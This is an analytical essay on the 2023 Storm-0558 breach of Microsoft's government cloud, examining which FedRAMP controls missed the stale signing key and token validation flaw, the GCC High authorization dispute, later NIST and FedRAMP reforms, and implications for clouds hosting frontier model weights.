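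None of these is a Marketplace record from mid-2023, so the level at the time of the breach is not certain, but it was very probably Moderate. The conflicting claims are fairly easy to reconcile, because Microsoft could apply High controls to GCC, and tell customers so, without any agency having authorized GCC at that level. Wakeman writes that Microsoft runs every version of Office 365 under one set of controls. He also advertises High "equivalency" for services that have passed High audits but lack FedRAMP's approval.

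The officials' mail depended on Entra, the enterprise identity system that logs users in, as well as on GCC. In his breakdown of GCC High, Wakeman places Entra under Azure's authorization, and he writes that both the commercial and government versions of Azure were authorized at High. If Microsoft divides GCC in the same way, officials kept their mail in a service authorized at Moderate but logged in through one authorized at High.

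### What the assessors had to examine

In 2014 the stolen key did not exist and Exchange Online did not yet use the common key list, so the original assessment could not have revealed either problem. Agencies therefore depended on FedRAMP's later checks to detect these changes.

Those checks cover only the systems inside the authorization boundary. Microsoft's 2021 privacy assessment gives a partial view of that boundary for Office 365. The text gives a total of seventeen main components and one optional one, but the table has nineteen main components. Exchange Online is among them, with a note that it uses the enterprise identity system to recognize users. Neither of Microsoft's two identity systems has its own entry.

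Wakeman's list of Azure services includes the enterprise system but not the consumer system, which the stolen key belonged to. The omission proves little, because the list ends with "many more". But Microsoft had an obvious reason to leave the consumer system outside a federal boundary. Officials do not use consumer accounts for government mail, and a consumer key was not supposed to open a government mailbox.

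A boundary that follows federal data could therefore seem sensible but leave out a system that put the data at risk. No official's mail had to pass through the consumer identity system, but Exchange Online accepted that system's keys, so anyone who stole one could get into the mail. An assessor who traced only the path of the data might never have reached the consumer system. Asking which keys Exchange Online accepted and who controlled each one would have revealed it.

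Splitting a service between two authorizations can create a similar problem. USDA explains that Office 365 runs on virtual machines inside Azure. The Office 365 team protects the operating system on each virtual machine, while Azure protects the underlying machines, the network and the buildings. USDA refers readers to Azure's own security plan for details of Azure's part. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but somebody still has to test how the two parts work together. The validation flaw was in how Exchange Online used the identity system's keys, so two assessors could each have approved their own part without noticing it.

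The corporate network that Storm-0558 entered in 2021 was probably also outside the boundary, at least in part. Microsoft's privacy assessment covers the service through which its staff connect remotely to Office 365 machines and describes detailed records of those connections. It doesn't list employees' laptops or the debugging environment where Microsoft thinks the group may have found the key. Microsoft dated this annual assessment 30 July 2021, while the group was in its corporate network. A privacy assessment wouldn't be expected to detect the intrusion, but federal customers had no better public account of what the assessors were examining.

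### The failures compared with the controls

Microsoft has not published its full assessment package. According to Wakeman, it offers the package for GCC High to customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement. The comparison below is therefore based on the wording of the controls and on assessors' usual methods, and its last column is inferred.

The controls in USDA's 2022 assessment come from the fourth revision of SP 800-53, the federal control catalog. Under that revision, FedRAMP's Moderate baseline had 325 controls and its High baseline had 421.

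| Failure | Nearest control | What it required | What High added | Would the usual evidence have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services still trusted a seven-year-old key | SC-12, key management | Manage keys under rules that the provider sets | Keep data available if users lose their keys | Possibly, if the assessor examined consumer keys |
| Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys | CM-4, analysis of changes | Consider how a system change affects security before making it | Try the change in a separate test environment | Only if Microsoft treated the stop as a system change |
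| Exchange Online did not check which users a key could sign for | AC-3, access enforcement | Allow only approved access | Nothing | Unlikely, because normal logins worked |
| No alarm went off for forged tokens | SI-4, monitoring | Watch for attacks, with objectives that the provider sets | Watch outbound traffic and privileged users more closely | Unlikely, because Microsoft had other monitoring |
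| Microsoft had no logs of the theft | AU-11, log retention | Keep logs for at least 90 days online, and longer offline under federal records rules | A minimum of one year | Unlikely, if the affected systems were outside the boundary |
| A compromised laptop joined the corporate network | AC-20, use of outside systems | Set conditions for access from systems the provider doesn't control | Nothing | Unlikely, because the laptop joined a different network |
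| Customers paid extra for the log that revealed the intrusion | AU-2, events to log | Be able to record listed events, including access to data | Nothing | No, because the control did not cover price |

The High baseline had almost a hundred more controls, but few of them bear on this attack. Longer log retention is the most relevant, but one year of logs in June 2023 would have gone back only to June 2022, too late if the theft took place in 2021, as Microsoft suspects. High also called for more monitoring, but it did not specifically require a provider to compare the tokens in use with those it had issued.

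Even the closest control is sometimes only loosely related to the failure. AC-20, for example, sets the conditions under which people may connect from outside systems. It does not require a company to search for intruders in every business it buys. Microsoft could have had acceptable rules for outside systems and still have given an engineer with a compromised laptop access to its corporate network.

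### Requirements that providers complete themselves

Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to do something or which requirements to follow. FedRAMP fills in some of these for every cloud provider and leaves others to the provider. This lets one catalog cover very different systems, but it also lets two providers satisfy the same control with very different practices.

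SC-12 let Microsoft decide how long to keep a signing key in use. The control required providers to manage cryptographic keys according to their own requirements for creating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying them. FedRAMP added that the cryptography had to meet federal standards, but it did not set a maximum age for a signing key. If a provider's policy allowed engineers to replace keys "when operationally appropriate", an assessor could confirm that the engineers followed the policy and approve the control, even if the engineers had not replaced a key for years.

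Another control, IA-5, requires organizations to change credentials at set intervals. It is written mainly for credentials that users and devices hold, such as passwords and certificates, whereas an identity system uses a signing key to sign the tokens that authenticate them. An assessor might have interpreted IA-5 to cover signing keys, but the control did not clearly require this.

SC-12 refers readers to NIST's more specific key management guide, SP 800-57, which already recommended using a private signing key for about one to three years. If FedRAMP had made that advice compulsory, Microsoft would have had to stop signing with the 2016 key by 2019. But services would still have accepted the key's signatures, so preventing the forgery would also have required a deadline for removing the old public key from the list.

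The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". It gave no control-by-control analysis, so it is unclear exactly which requirements it meant. The wording of SC-12 supports its view on key management. Its point about tokens is also persuasive, because the baseline had general controls for logins and access but none that specifically required a provider to reject tokens it had not issued.

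SI-4, the monitoring control, gave Microsoft similar freedom. It required providers to look for attacks and unauthorized use but let them choose many of the objectives and methods. An assessor would normally check that the monitoring tools worked, that they covered the right machines and that staff responded to alerts. Microsoft could have passed all these checks without an alert for forged tokens. To find the gap, the assessor would have had to think of this attack and ask whether Microsoft would detect it.

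The old key should have been easier to find. It stayed valid for 26 months after its certificate expired, long enough for at least two annual assessments. Anyone who checked the dates on Microsoft's public list could have asked why the key was still valid.

An assessor could still have missed the unrotated consumer signing key by sampling only the enterprise identity system, where key rotation was automatic. That sample might have given the assessor good evidence that Microsoft managed its keys well. Federal assessors had less reason to look at the consumer system.

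### A missing check that normal tests would not find

Unlike the aged key, the validation flaw clearly violated the purpose of an existing control, AC-3, which required the system to allow only approved access. Exchange Online let intruders read government mail. A more detailed requirement might have helped, but the main difficulty was detecting that Microsoft had failed to meet the existing one.

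An assessor can test access enforcement by creating two accounts, giving one permission to open a mailbox and trying both. Exchange Online would have passed this test, and it would also have rejected a wrong password, an expired token or a token with a broken signature. The flaw appeared only when a consumer key had signed a token for an enterprise user, which never happened in normal use.

FedRAMP requires a yearly penetration test, in which testers try to break into a service as an attacker would. In one standard scenario, they start with an account at one customer and try to reach another customer's data. This is close to what Storm-0558 did, but the testers would not normally have had Microsoft's private signing key. Microsoft could have signed a harmless test token for them without handing over the key, but it would first have had to consider that someone might steal a consumer key and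 use it against enterprise mail.

FedRAMP also expected developers to test their own code and analyze it with automated tools. These tools are good at finding known types of dangerous code, but they are less reliable at detecting a missing business rule, because they have to be set up to check for that rule. In this case, the rule was in Microsoft's documentation, and the mail developers thought the library was already enforcing it. A tool could have inspected all of their code without detecting that the rule was missing.

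It is unfair to blame an assessor for missing the flaw just because the consequences were serious. Microsoft wrote both the identity system and the mail service and did not notice the flaw either. But the fact that both missed it is also a reason to be cautious about what an assessment can prove, because a report that access controls passed their tests applies only to the cases the assessor tried.

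### Changes between assessments

In 2021, after the service had been authorized, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys, one of two decisions that changed the risk. Even if the consumer system had been inside the authorization boundary, Microsoft's engineers might not have considered leaving a key in place a change that needed a security analysis.

The second decision was to move the mail systems to the common key list in 2022. This should have attracted more attention because it changed which keys the systems accepted as proof of a user's identity. FedRAMP expects providers to report significant changes and analyze their effect on security, but the public record does not show whether Microsoft reported this one. Users logged in as before, so the change may have seemed like routine maintenance.

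A review of the 2022 change was probably FedRAMP's best chance to prevent the breach of government mail. A reviewer who knew nothing about the theft could have caught the flaw by asking why a service for government employees had started downloading consumer keys, and by requesting a test showing that those keys could not open enterprise mailboxes. Asking only whether logins still worked would not have exposed the problem.

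### What monthly scans and annual assessments find

FedRAMP's continuous monitoring is mostly a way to keep known weaknesses under control. At least once a month, providers run automated scans of their servers, databases and web applications to check for outdated software, unsafe settings and other known faults. The provider normally has 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

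Vulnerability scanning catches many of the flaws that attackers use every day. If a server is running a program with a published flaw, a scanner can detect the version and flag it for an update. But the missing check in Exchange Online was a flaw in Microsoft's own code, and nobody had published it. A scanner could log in with a genuine account and find nothing unusual.

The schedule also was not designed to stop an intrusion in progress. If a scan had discovered the flaw on 15 May 2023, the day Storm-0558 first entered mailboxes by Microsoft's dating, Microsoft could have taken until 14 June to repair it and still met the 30-day deadline. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. Microsoft would probably have acted much faster on such a serious flaw, but the monthly process would not have required it to.

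The third-party assessor returns once a year to read documents, interview staff and test samples of the system. It tests a core set of controls every year and must cover the others at least once every three years, so the annual assessment does not repeat every test from the original authorization. Wakeman explains that the assessment plan for GCC High lists the controls selected for that year.

Because this schedule does not require every control to be tested each year, a long time could pass between a bad decision and the next test of the affected control. If an assessor had tested a control outside the core set in early 2021, before Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys, the next required test might not have come until early 2024. The actual schedule for Microsoft's key management control is not public.

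The quality of the evidence also depends on what the provider shares. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two firms had found it "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft about GCC High. One of those firms, Kratos, said it would never approve a product it could not fully examine. No similar account of the GCC assessments is public, so poor cooperation may explain the missed faults there, but this has not been established.

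Better cooperation on the subjects reviewers usually raised might not have helped much. In the GCC High review, they spent a long time asking where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. That encryption protects mail from interception in transit, but Exchange Online decrypts messages for anyone with a token it accepts.

### Why authorization did not detect the intruders

FedRAMP left Microsoft and its customers to detect attacks. Microsoft had no alert for the forged tokens. Its customers needed good logs, but the authorization did not guarantee that their subscriptions would include the most useful log.

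Under the fourth revision, FedRAMP's AU-2 list of events for web applications included access to data, which fairly describes opening an email. Microsoft's 2021 privacy assessment also states that each Office 365 team must meet standards for logging access to customer data. But a provider could meet a requirement to record events without giving customers every record, which may explain how the service could meet AU-2 while the Commerce Department had no log of what the intruders had read.

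Cloud providers and their customers divide many security duties. According to Wakeman, the package for GCC High includes a matrix showing which controls belong to Microsoft, which belong to the customer and which they share. This division is sensible because Microsoft cannot know how every agency normally uses email. But an agency can do its share only if it receives the evidence it needs, and in 2023 most of the victims did not receive it.

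The public documents also focus on people who enter the system in expected ways. Microsoft's privacy assessment describes background checks, training and temporary permissions for employees who need to see customer data. It recommends that agencies manage their own logins so they can set password rules and require additional authentication factors. USDA required its users to log in with government identity cards. These measures help against a careless employee or a stolen password, but Storm-0558 skipped the login and did not need an employee's permission.

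FedRAMP checked for identity cards, staff screening and software updates, which protect against common and serious threats. But these protections all depended on Exchange Online correctly deciding which tokens to trust. When the service trusted the wrong ones, an agency could follow all its other rules and still have its mail stolen.

### Whether one breach discredits the program

FedRAMP's baseline addresses Storm-0558's usual methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and may have made Microsoft's service harder to enter that way. The public hears about successful intrusions, but attacks that failed because a provider had updated a server or required a second login factor are hard to count, so a single breach cannot show that FedRAMP authorization is worthless.

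Comparing how often government and commercial customers lost mail would also reveal little about FedRAMP's effect. Birkholz and Kumar wrote that Microsoft used most of the same technology and processes in its commercial plans, which shared a service with GCC. A university or private company could therefore benefit from Microsoft's work for FedRAMP and still be exposed to the same validation flaw.

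The realistic alternative for many agencies was to keep running their own servers, which could also be insecure. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement over old government data centers. The department had already chosen GCC High and so had reason to defend it, but its view is plausible because a large provider can repair a fault for all its customers within days, while agencies might take months to update their own machines.

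These are good reasons not to abandon authorization, but they do not address the criticism about signing keys. A breach of one badly maintained server may expose one agency, while this key exposed nearly every Exchange Online customer at once. A program could prevent many ordinary intrusions and still give too little attention to faults that expose so many customers.

Agencies could also easily take authorization as evidence that assessors had tested more than they had. In its 2022 assessment, USDA considered the risk that unauthorized people might access information in Office 365. It judged this risk to be under control partly because its employees used identity cards and Office 365 was regularly reviewed as a FedRAMP-approved service. Fourteen months later, Storm-0558 was reading government mail using tokens that required no identity card and were signed with a key that those reviews may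 never have covered.

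## What the government changed in cloud authorization

When Microsoft disclosed the breach in July 2023, FedRAMP had already spent three years reviewing GCC High, the more isolated version of Microsoft's government cloud. The breach made FedRAMP stricter, and that October it ended the review because Microsoft had not answered its questions. Fourteen months later, FedRAMP authorized GCC High with its main questions still unanswered, because agencies were already using the product and reviewers saw little choice.

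ProPublica based its 2026 account on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several people spoke anonymously, and the former reviewers had reason to defend their own work. The outline of the account is still fairly reliable, because Microsoft acknowledged the long dispute and people on both sides spoke on the record.

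### The missing diagrams

GCC High reached FedRAMP in April 2020, after an outside assessor evaluated it and the Justice Department approved it. FedRAMP might once have accepted their work with little checking of its own. But about that time the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs, found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had authorized many services despite missing details. FedRAMP's staff began examining new packages more closely.

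The reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams, which trace the route data takes between servers and mark where it is encrypted and decrypted. Without one, a reviewer can't check whether mail that a provider says it encrypts in transit is unprotected on part of the route. Microsoft said that drawing one for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where the encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted, and these reviewers never got to the other services.

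John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, admitted that something was always missing from the company's drawings but said FedRAMP had no standard for them. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise." The template and the reviewers' statement that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail both weaken this defense. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers gave a more worrying explanation. They said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled over the years to map its products, which are partly built on decades-old code. Microsoft objects to one reviewer's word "spaghetti" but says its work to separate and harden its systems is continuous.

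The outside assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos, had the same trouble getting information from Microsoft, and in 2020 they privately told FedRAMP so, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on criticism they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. FedRAMP might otherwise have missed the warning, but an agency that read only the official report would not have seen it. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should press Microsoft harder.

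Kratos stands by its assessment and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. It disagreed with the corrective plan but gave some assessors more training. It also denies that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. The GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about private warnings, but said assessors should record such problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them.

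### The White House call

In the summer of 2023, Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, asked FedRAMP for a briefing because FedRAMP had authorized GCC, the service that ProPublica says Storm-0558 breached. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, left the call understanding that he had to hold every provider to the same standards, that the White House would back him if he stood firm, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers broke into a service it had authorized. DeRusha confirmed this account. He also served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which recommended changes to FedRAMP the following year.

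In October 2023, Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted authorization. His staff had spent 480 hours on GCC High and held 18 technical sessions, but they still could not see how Microsoft encrypted all its data. That is twelve weeks of work for one full-time reviewer, spread over more than three years, which isn't much for a product with so many services.

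FedRAMP had been asking for the diagrams since 2020. The breach gave this demand political support, even though the diagrams concerned encryption rather than the keys and tokens that Storm-0558 had exploited.

Bergin urged the Justice Department to use its influence on Microsoft's behalf, according to an official there. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the assessor and the department had already found. Rogers had approved GCC High herself in 2020, and without FedRAMP's authorization she risked being blamed for any serious breach of it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to the GCC High decisions. According to the company, she maintains that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and improperly dismissed her department's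 evaluation.

After the review of GCC High stalled, Pentagon officials also called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft had sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as meeting them. Some contractors worried that they were out of compliance and might lose contracts.

### Authorization without confidence

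Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. His new team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence. It got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found problems it considered fundamental in both the evidence and the documents, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. FedRAMP's monthly monitoring is supposed to oversee these routine tasks. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

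FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product, and that authorizing it with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and advised agencies to review the package carefully.

FedRAMP lists four agency authorizations for GCC High, compared with 97 for GCC. Each authorization is a single approval letter, which can cover a department as large as Justice, and defense contractors would not be counted. FedRAMP was probably responding more to the importance of a few users than to their number.

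The decision to authorize GCC High is easier to defend than the years of delay before it. Moving a department to another cloud is expensive and creates new risks, and the conditions of the authorization gave FedRAMP some continuing leverage over Microsoft. But FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use GCC High during the review, so each year of delay made it harder to refuse authorization. By 2024, a refusal would have protected agencies only if someone had also made them stop using the product.

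Microsoft told ProPublica it had never received the team's findings from FedRAMP and has since met the authorization's conditions. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said they sounded like a reason to reject a product.

Microsoft also replied publicly in *Built on Trust*, where vice president Lorimer (2026) blamed "flawed reporting" for undermining confidence in FedRAMP and in Microsoft's products. He called the review comprehensive and exhaustive, which is hard to accept because the team worked through only two of the many services in the final review. He also wrote that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large cloud service, and that FedRAMP authorizations usually come with plans for fixing the remaining weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, and ProPublica also reports that conditional authorizations were not unusual. But Lorimer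 did not mention the diagrams, the end of the talks in 2023 or the reviewers' lack of confidence.

The GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP had made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since the product arrived in 2020.

### The engineers in China

Another gap in the GCC High package came to light after the authorization. In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department's rules allow only US citizens to help operate or maintain its systems, unless the department grants a waiver. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers.

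Microsoft says it told Justice Department officials before 2020 that it used China-based engineers in government systems. A Justice employee says officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting. Both could be right if the officials Microsoft told in person had left or had not told their colleagues. Microsoft has since stopped the practice.

Whichever account is right, other agencies could not have learned about the engineers from the plan. This is a weakness of the principle of "do once, use many times". An agency that reuses another's authorization gets the written package, but not what the provider may have told the first agency in conversation.

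### What became of the Board's advice

Seven of the Board's 25 recommendations concern the standards and checks for government clouds:

| No. | What the Board wanted | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | CISA checks every year which security designs the major providers use, and publishes the results | No sign of published results |
| 8 | NIST covers the risks of cloud identity systems better in its control catalog | Partly done, through a new control that no NIST baseline requires |
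| 21 | FedRAMP sets a threshold for re-examining old authorizations, based on how widely agencies use a service and how sensitive it is | At most partly done, through new rules for all providers |
| 22 | FedRAMP sets up a technical advisory group with the Office of Management and Budget | Unclear |
| 23 | FedRAMP can order special expert reviews in high-impact cases | No sign of such a review of GCC |
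| 24 | FedRAMP requires better logs and makes providers give them to customers for free | Microsoft has made its logs free, but it is unclear whether FedRAMP requires this of anyone |
| 25 | NIST keeps adding and removing baseline controls as threats change | NIST has updated the catalog but not the baselines |

CISA could have carried out recommendation 7 without changing the control catalog. The Board wanted CISA to name any company that refused to provide information. An agency choosing an email service could then have compared how providers rotate their keys and whether they check tokens against a record of those they issued. Agencies now have to rely mainly on what each provider chooses to publish.

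GCC is the best test of recommendations 21 and 23 because it is an old, widely used service that Storm-0558 reportedly breached. FedRAMP has not publicly said that it re-examined GCC after the breach.

For such services, the Board wanted FedRAMP to work with CISA and NIST on extra requirements for critical components, such as the systems that log users in, and to adjust the rest of the baseline so that providers could concentrate on them. These changes would have addressed the 2023 baselines' thin coverage of signing keys.

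Recommendation 24 still matters even though Microsoft no longer charges for the logs that revealed the breach. The Board found that other providers lacked comparable logs for some important business data. A FedRAMP rule would cover every provider and prevent any of them from charging for the logs later. If the logs also covered the provider's own staff, as the Board wanted, an agency could notice access by maintenance engineers it did not know about.

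### A control that no baseline requires

NIST had started revising the control catalog before the Board issued its report. In October 2023 it proposed a new control for identity systems and allowed two weeks for comments instead of the usual 30 to 90 days. Victoria Yan Pillitteri, a NIST manager, told Federal News Network that the severity of the vulnerability justified the hurry. She would not single out Microsoft but said the issue was "a gap that we had in our control catalog". NIST published the control, IA-13, on 7 November.

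IA-13 itself is broad. It asks an organization to use identity providers and authorization servers, the systems that log users in and issue tokens, to manage who can access what. Three enhancements make it more specific:

- **IA-13(1)** covers the keys that protect tokens. The organization must generate and manage them properly and protect them from disclosure and misuse.
- **IA-13(2)** requires the organization to verify the source and integrity of a token before granting access.
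- **IA-13(3)** covers the life of a token, including how long it lasts, which services it works for and how the organization revokes it.

The second enhancement, IA-13(2), comes close to describing the check that Exchange Online lacked. It would require an assessor to ask how the service establishes who signed a token, which AC-3, the general access control in force in 2023, did not require. That question might not have led to a test with a consumer key, but it would at least have directed the assessor to the part of the system where the check was missing.

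The first enhancement is weaker because it sets no maximum age for a key. SC-12, the key management control that applied in 2023, has the same gap. Microsoft might therefore have claimed to meet the enhancement with a key from 2016.

The larger problem is that organizations can ignore these changes. NIST (2023) explained that the control and its enhancements are not in any of its baselines, and that organizations could put off the changes until the next major release of the catalog, which had no date. Pillitteri told Federal News Network, "So we're not saying you have to do it, but it's good advice." CSF Tools' *IA-13*, an online copy of the control, still marks it "N/A" at the Low, Moderate and High levels. In August 2025, NIST updated the catalog again, this time to address software updates and testing, and again left the baselines unchanged.

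FedRAMP builds its own baselines from NIST's catalog, so it could require IA-13 without waiting for NIST. But it released its current set in May 2023, five months before the control existed. A provider assessed against that set did not have to show that it met IA-13, even at the High level.

### Guidance on forged tokens

On 16 January 2025, President Biden signed a cybersecurity order that directed NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers should manage access tokens and cryptographic keys. President Trump amended the order that June but kept this directive, along with provisions on updating FedRAMP, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. The Board's members, however, had lost their seats in January.

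*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft that NIST published in December 2025, gives the kind of detail that IA-13 lacks. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) prepared it with CISA and the National Security Agency, and drew on a cloud security workshop that CISA's industry partnership held in June 2025.

They describe the 2023 breach without naming Microsoft and say that someone had "inadvertently exposed" the key. Microsoft considers this likely but has never established it.

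The draft recommends a limit on how long an organization should use each signing key:

| Where the key is used | Longest recommended use |
|---|---|
| A provider's cloud, with one key for several customers | 30 days |
| A provider's cloud, with a separate key for each customer | 3 months |
| An agency's own system | 1 year |

Shared keys have shorter time limits because someone who steals one can reach more victims. Access tokens should generally last no more than an hour. Storage rules are also stricter where a stolen key could do more harm. Systems at the Moderate level or above must protect signing keys with hardware, and those at the High level must use dedicated hardware security modules.

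Galluzzo and Regenscheid also address the validation flaw. Providers must limit each key to the smallest reasonable group of customers and make sure it does not work outside that group. In their example, a key from a provider's commercial service should not be valid in its FedRAMP-approved environment. If Microsoft had followed this rule, the stolen key would not have opened government mailboxes.

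The draft is less strict about retiring old keys. It says only that organizations "should" remove an outdated public key from the published list, not that they "must." Microsoft failed at this step with the 2016 key. A provider could follow the draft's firm requirements on key storage and still leave an old key on its list for years. The final version would be stronger if it set a deadline for removal.

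The draft also covers stateful tokens only briefly, though that design would have made the most difference in this breach. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that stateful systems are usually considered more secure but harder to run on a large scale. They leave the choice to providers and agencies and write their controls for systems that rely on signed tokens alone.

This advice is voluntary, even where it says "must", unless a government policy or a contract requires it. The comment period for Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. FedRAMP could make the advice mandatory. But while preparing its 2026 rules, it proposed revising its guidance on five families of controls, including the identity family that contains IA-13. It explained that much of the old guidance was out of date and that the changes were "designed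 to lower the burden". That could mean dropping instructions that no longer help anyone, but it makes new requirements for signing keys seem less likely.

### FedRAMP 20x

The government has put more effort into making authorization faster. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched a reform called 20x, meant to rely more on automated evidence and less on long written packages. Lorimer welcomed it as a way to reduce the backlog while keeping reviews rigorous. The older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the control catalog, remains open.

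FedRAMP has brought both routes under its *Consolidated Rules for 2026*. Since 4 July 2026, new applicants on the 20x route have had to follow the rules, and other providers have been able to opt in. The rules become compulsory for everyone else on 1 January 2027, but providers that already have a certification have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply. The rules run until the end of 2028. They will cover old services such as GCC on the same schedule as other services, although the Board wanted FedRAMP to give priority to those whose failure would do the most harm.

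FedRAMP also now calls services "certified" and puts them in four classes, A to D. GCC High is in Class D, which corresponds to the old High impact level. The impact levels described how much harm a breach could do, but FedRAMP explains the classes by how much documentation and regular reporting it requires.

ProPublica reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, slashed FedRAMP's staff and budget. About two dozen employees remain, and the annual budget is $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP says it operates "with an absolute minimum of support staff". Meanwhile, it has announced record numbers of authorizations. Former staff members describe the program as little more than a rubber stamp, but the GSA says oversight has become stronger.

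A program could speed up either by working better or by checking less, so the number of authorizations can't settle this argument. Automation should help with routine evidence, such as whether a provider has updated its servers. It would have helped much less with GCC High, where reviewers spent years trying to get information that Microsoft did not supply, and it might not have caught the missing check in Exchange Online. With so few staff, FedRAMP has less time to ask skeptical questions that might reveal problems nobody has thought to write an automated check for.

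### Who judges whether a cloud is safe

These changes reflect a disagreement about whether FedRAMP should judge a cloud's security or only give agencies the information to judge it themselves. The White House took the first view in its summer 2024 memorandum, which said that FedRAMP must be able to conduct "rigorous reviews", make providers fix weaknesses quickly, and validate their "complex architectures and encryption schemes". FedRAMP had been trying to do much the same with GCC High. The GSA now takes the second view, that FedRAMP should supply the information and leave the judgment to agencies.

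The White House does not appear to have withdrawn the memorandum, and FedRAMP cited it as a reason for revising its old guidance. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memorandum, told ProPublica that after a security failure the public doesn't expect FedRAMP "to say they're just a paper-pusher". Bergin took a third position in the GCC High dispute, arguing that the accredited assessors are responsible for evaluating a product's security. If FedRAMP didn't trust their answers, he said, it should have raised this with them.

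There is a good case for the GSA's view. An agency knows how sensitive its data is and what it would lose if a service failed. Strict central review also left FedRAMP unable to keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews and started using products before FedRAMP had finished its own. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise make each agency responsible for a thorough risk assessment.

But they also acknowledge that agencies do not always get the information they need about the cloud services they buy. FedRAMP's specialists could not understand GCC High after 480 hours and 18 meetings with its engineers. A small agency with a few security staff would probably do no better, and it would have less influence over Microsoft. Bergin's proposal has a similar weakness, because assessors depend on the provider for both information and payment. Central review is still the more realistic way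 to get expert scrutiny of a complex cloud, if FedRAMP has enough staff and can stop agencies from adopting a product too early.

The GCC High authorization is hard to justify even by the GSA's narrower standard. The reviewers concluded that Microsoft's poor documentation impaired "the ability to make informed risk decisions", which the GSA says FedRAMP exists to support. FedRAMP warned agencies in a report that information was missing, but couldn't tell them what it would have shown.

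A program that relies on providers' statements also needs a way to punish false ones. The GSA says it refers credible evidence of false statements to investigators. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform and hiding faults from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government. The threat of prosecution may deter lies, but it is much less useful when a provider leaves questions unanswered. Any investigation of GCC High would also fall to the Justice Department, which approved the product and still uses it.

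## What the breach implies for clouds that hold frontier model weights

Federal agencies now use commercial AI models through FedRAMP-authorized clouds. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers it uses to turn a prompt into an answer, so copying them copies the model. Storm-0558 used one stolen signing key to open mailboxes across Microsoft's cloud, so a developer that keeps weights in a cloud has good reason to ask what a similar key would open there.

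No theft of frontier weights using a forged token appears to be publicly known, so the comparison with email is an inference from how clouds control access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked: a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, in a leak that became public in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a forged token.

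### Frontier models in authorized clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for government and regulated customers. In May 2025, AWS (2025) announced FedRAMP High approval for four models in GovCloud: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Customers use them through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several developers. *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (AWS, 2026) reports the same approval for three more model families in June 2026, but does not say which versions of OpenAI's GPT models it covers.

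The newer Claude Opus 4.8 also became available in GovCloud in the second half of June 2026, according to AWS (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, which Amazon calls Anthropic's most capable frontier model, followed on 1 September. AWS (2026) did not mention FedRAMP when it announced Fable 5.1, so an agency would have to check whether the authorization covers the model as well as the cloud that hosts it. Anthropic also lists Google Cloud's Vertex AI as a way to use Claude at the FedRAMP High level.

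Theft matters only for the models whose weights are secret. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have published the weights of Llama, GPT OSS and Nemotron, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep those of Claude and the main GPT models secret. A server has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so the authorized clouds almost certainly contain copies of these secret weights.

FedRAMP wasn't designed to protect frontier model weights. Assessors focus mainly on federal data, such as the prompts that officials type. The weights belong to the developer, so assessors may see them as just another part of the provider's software.

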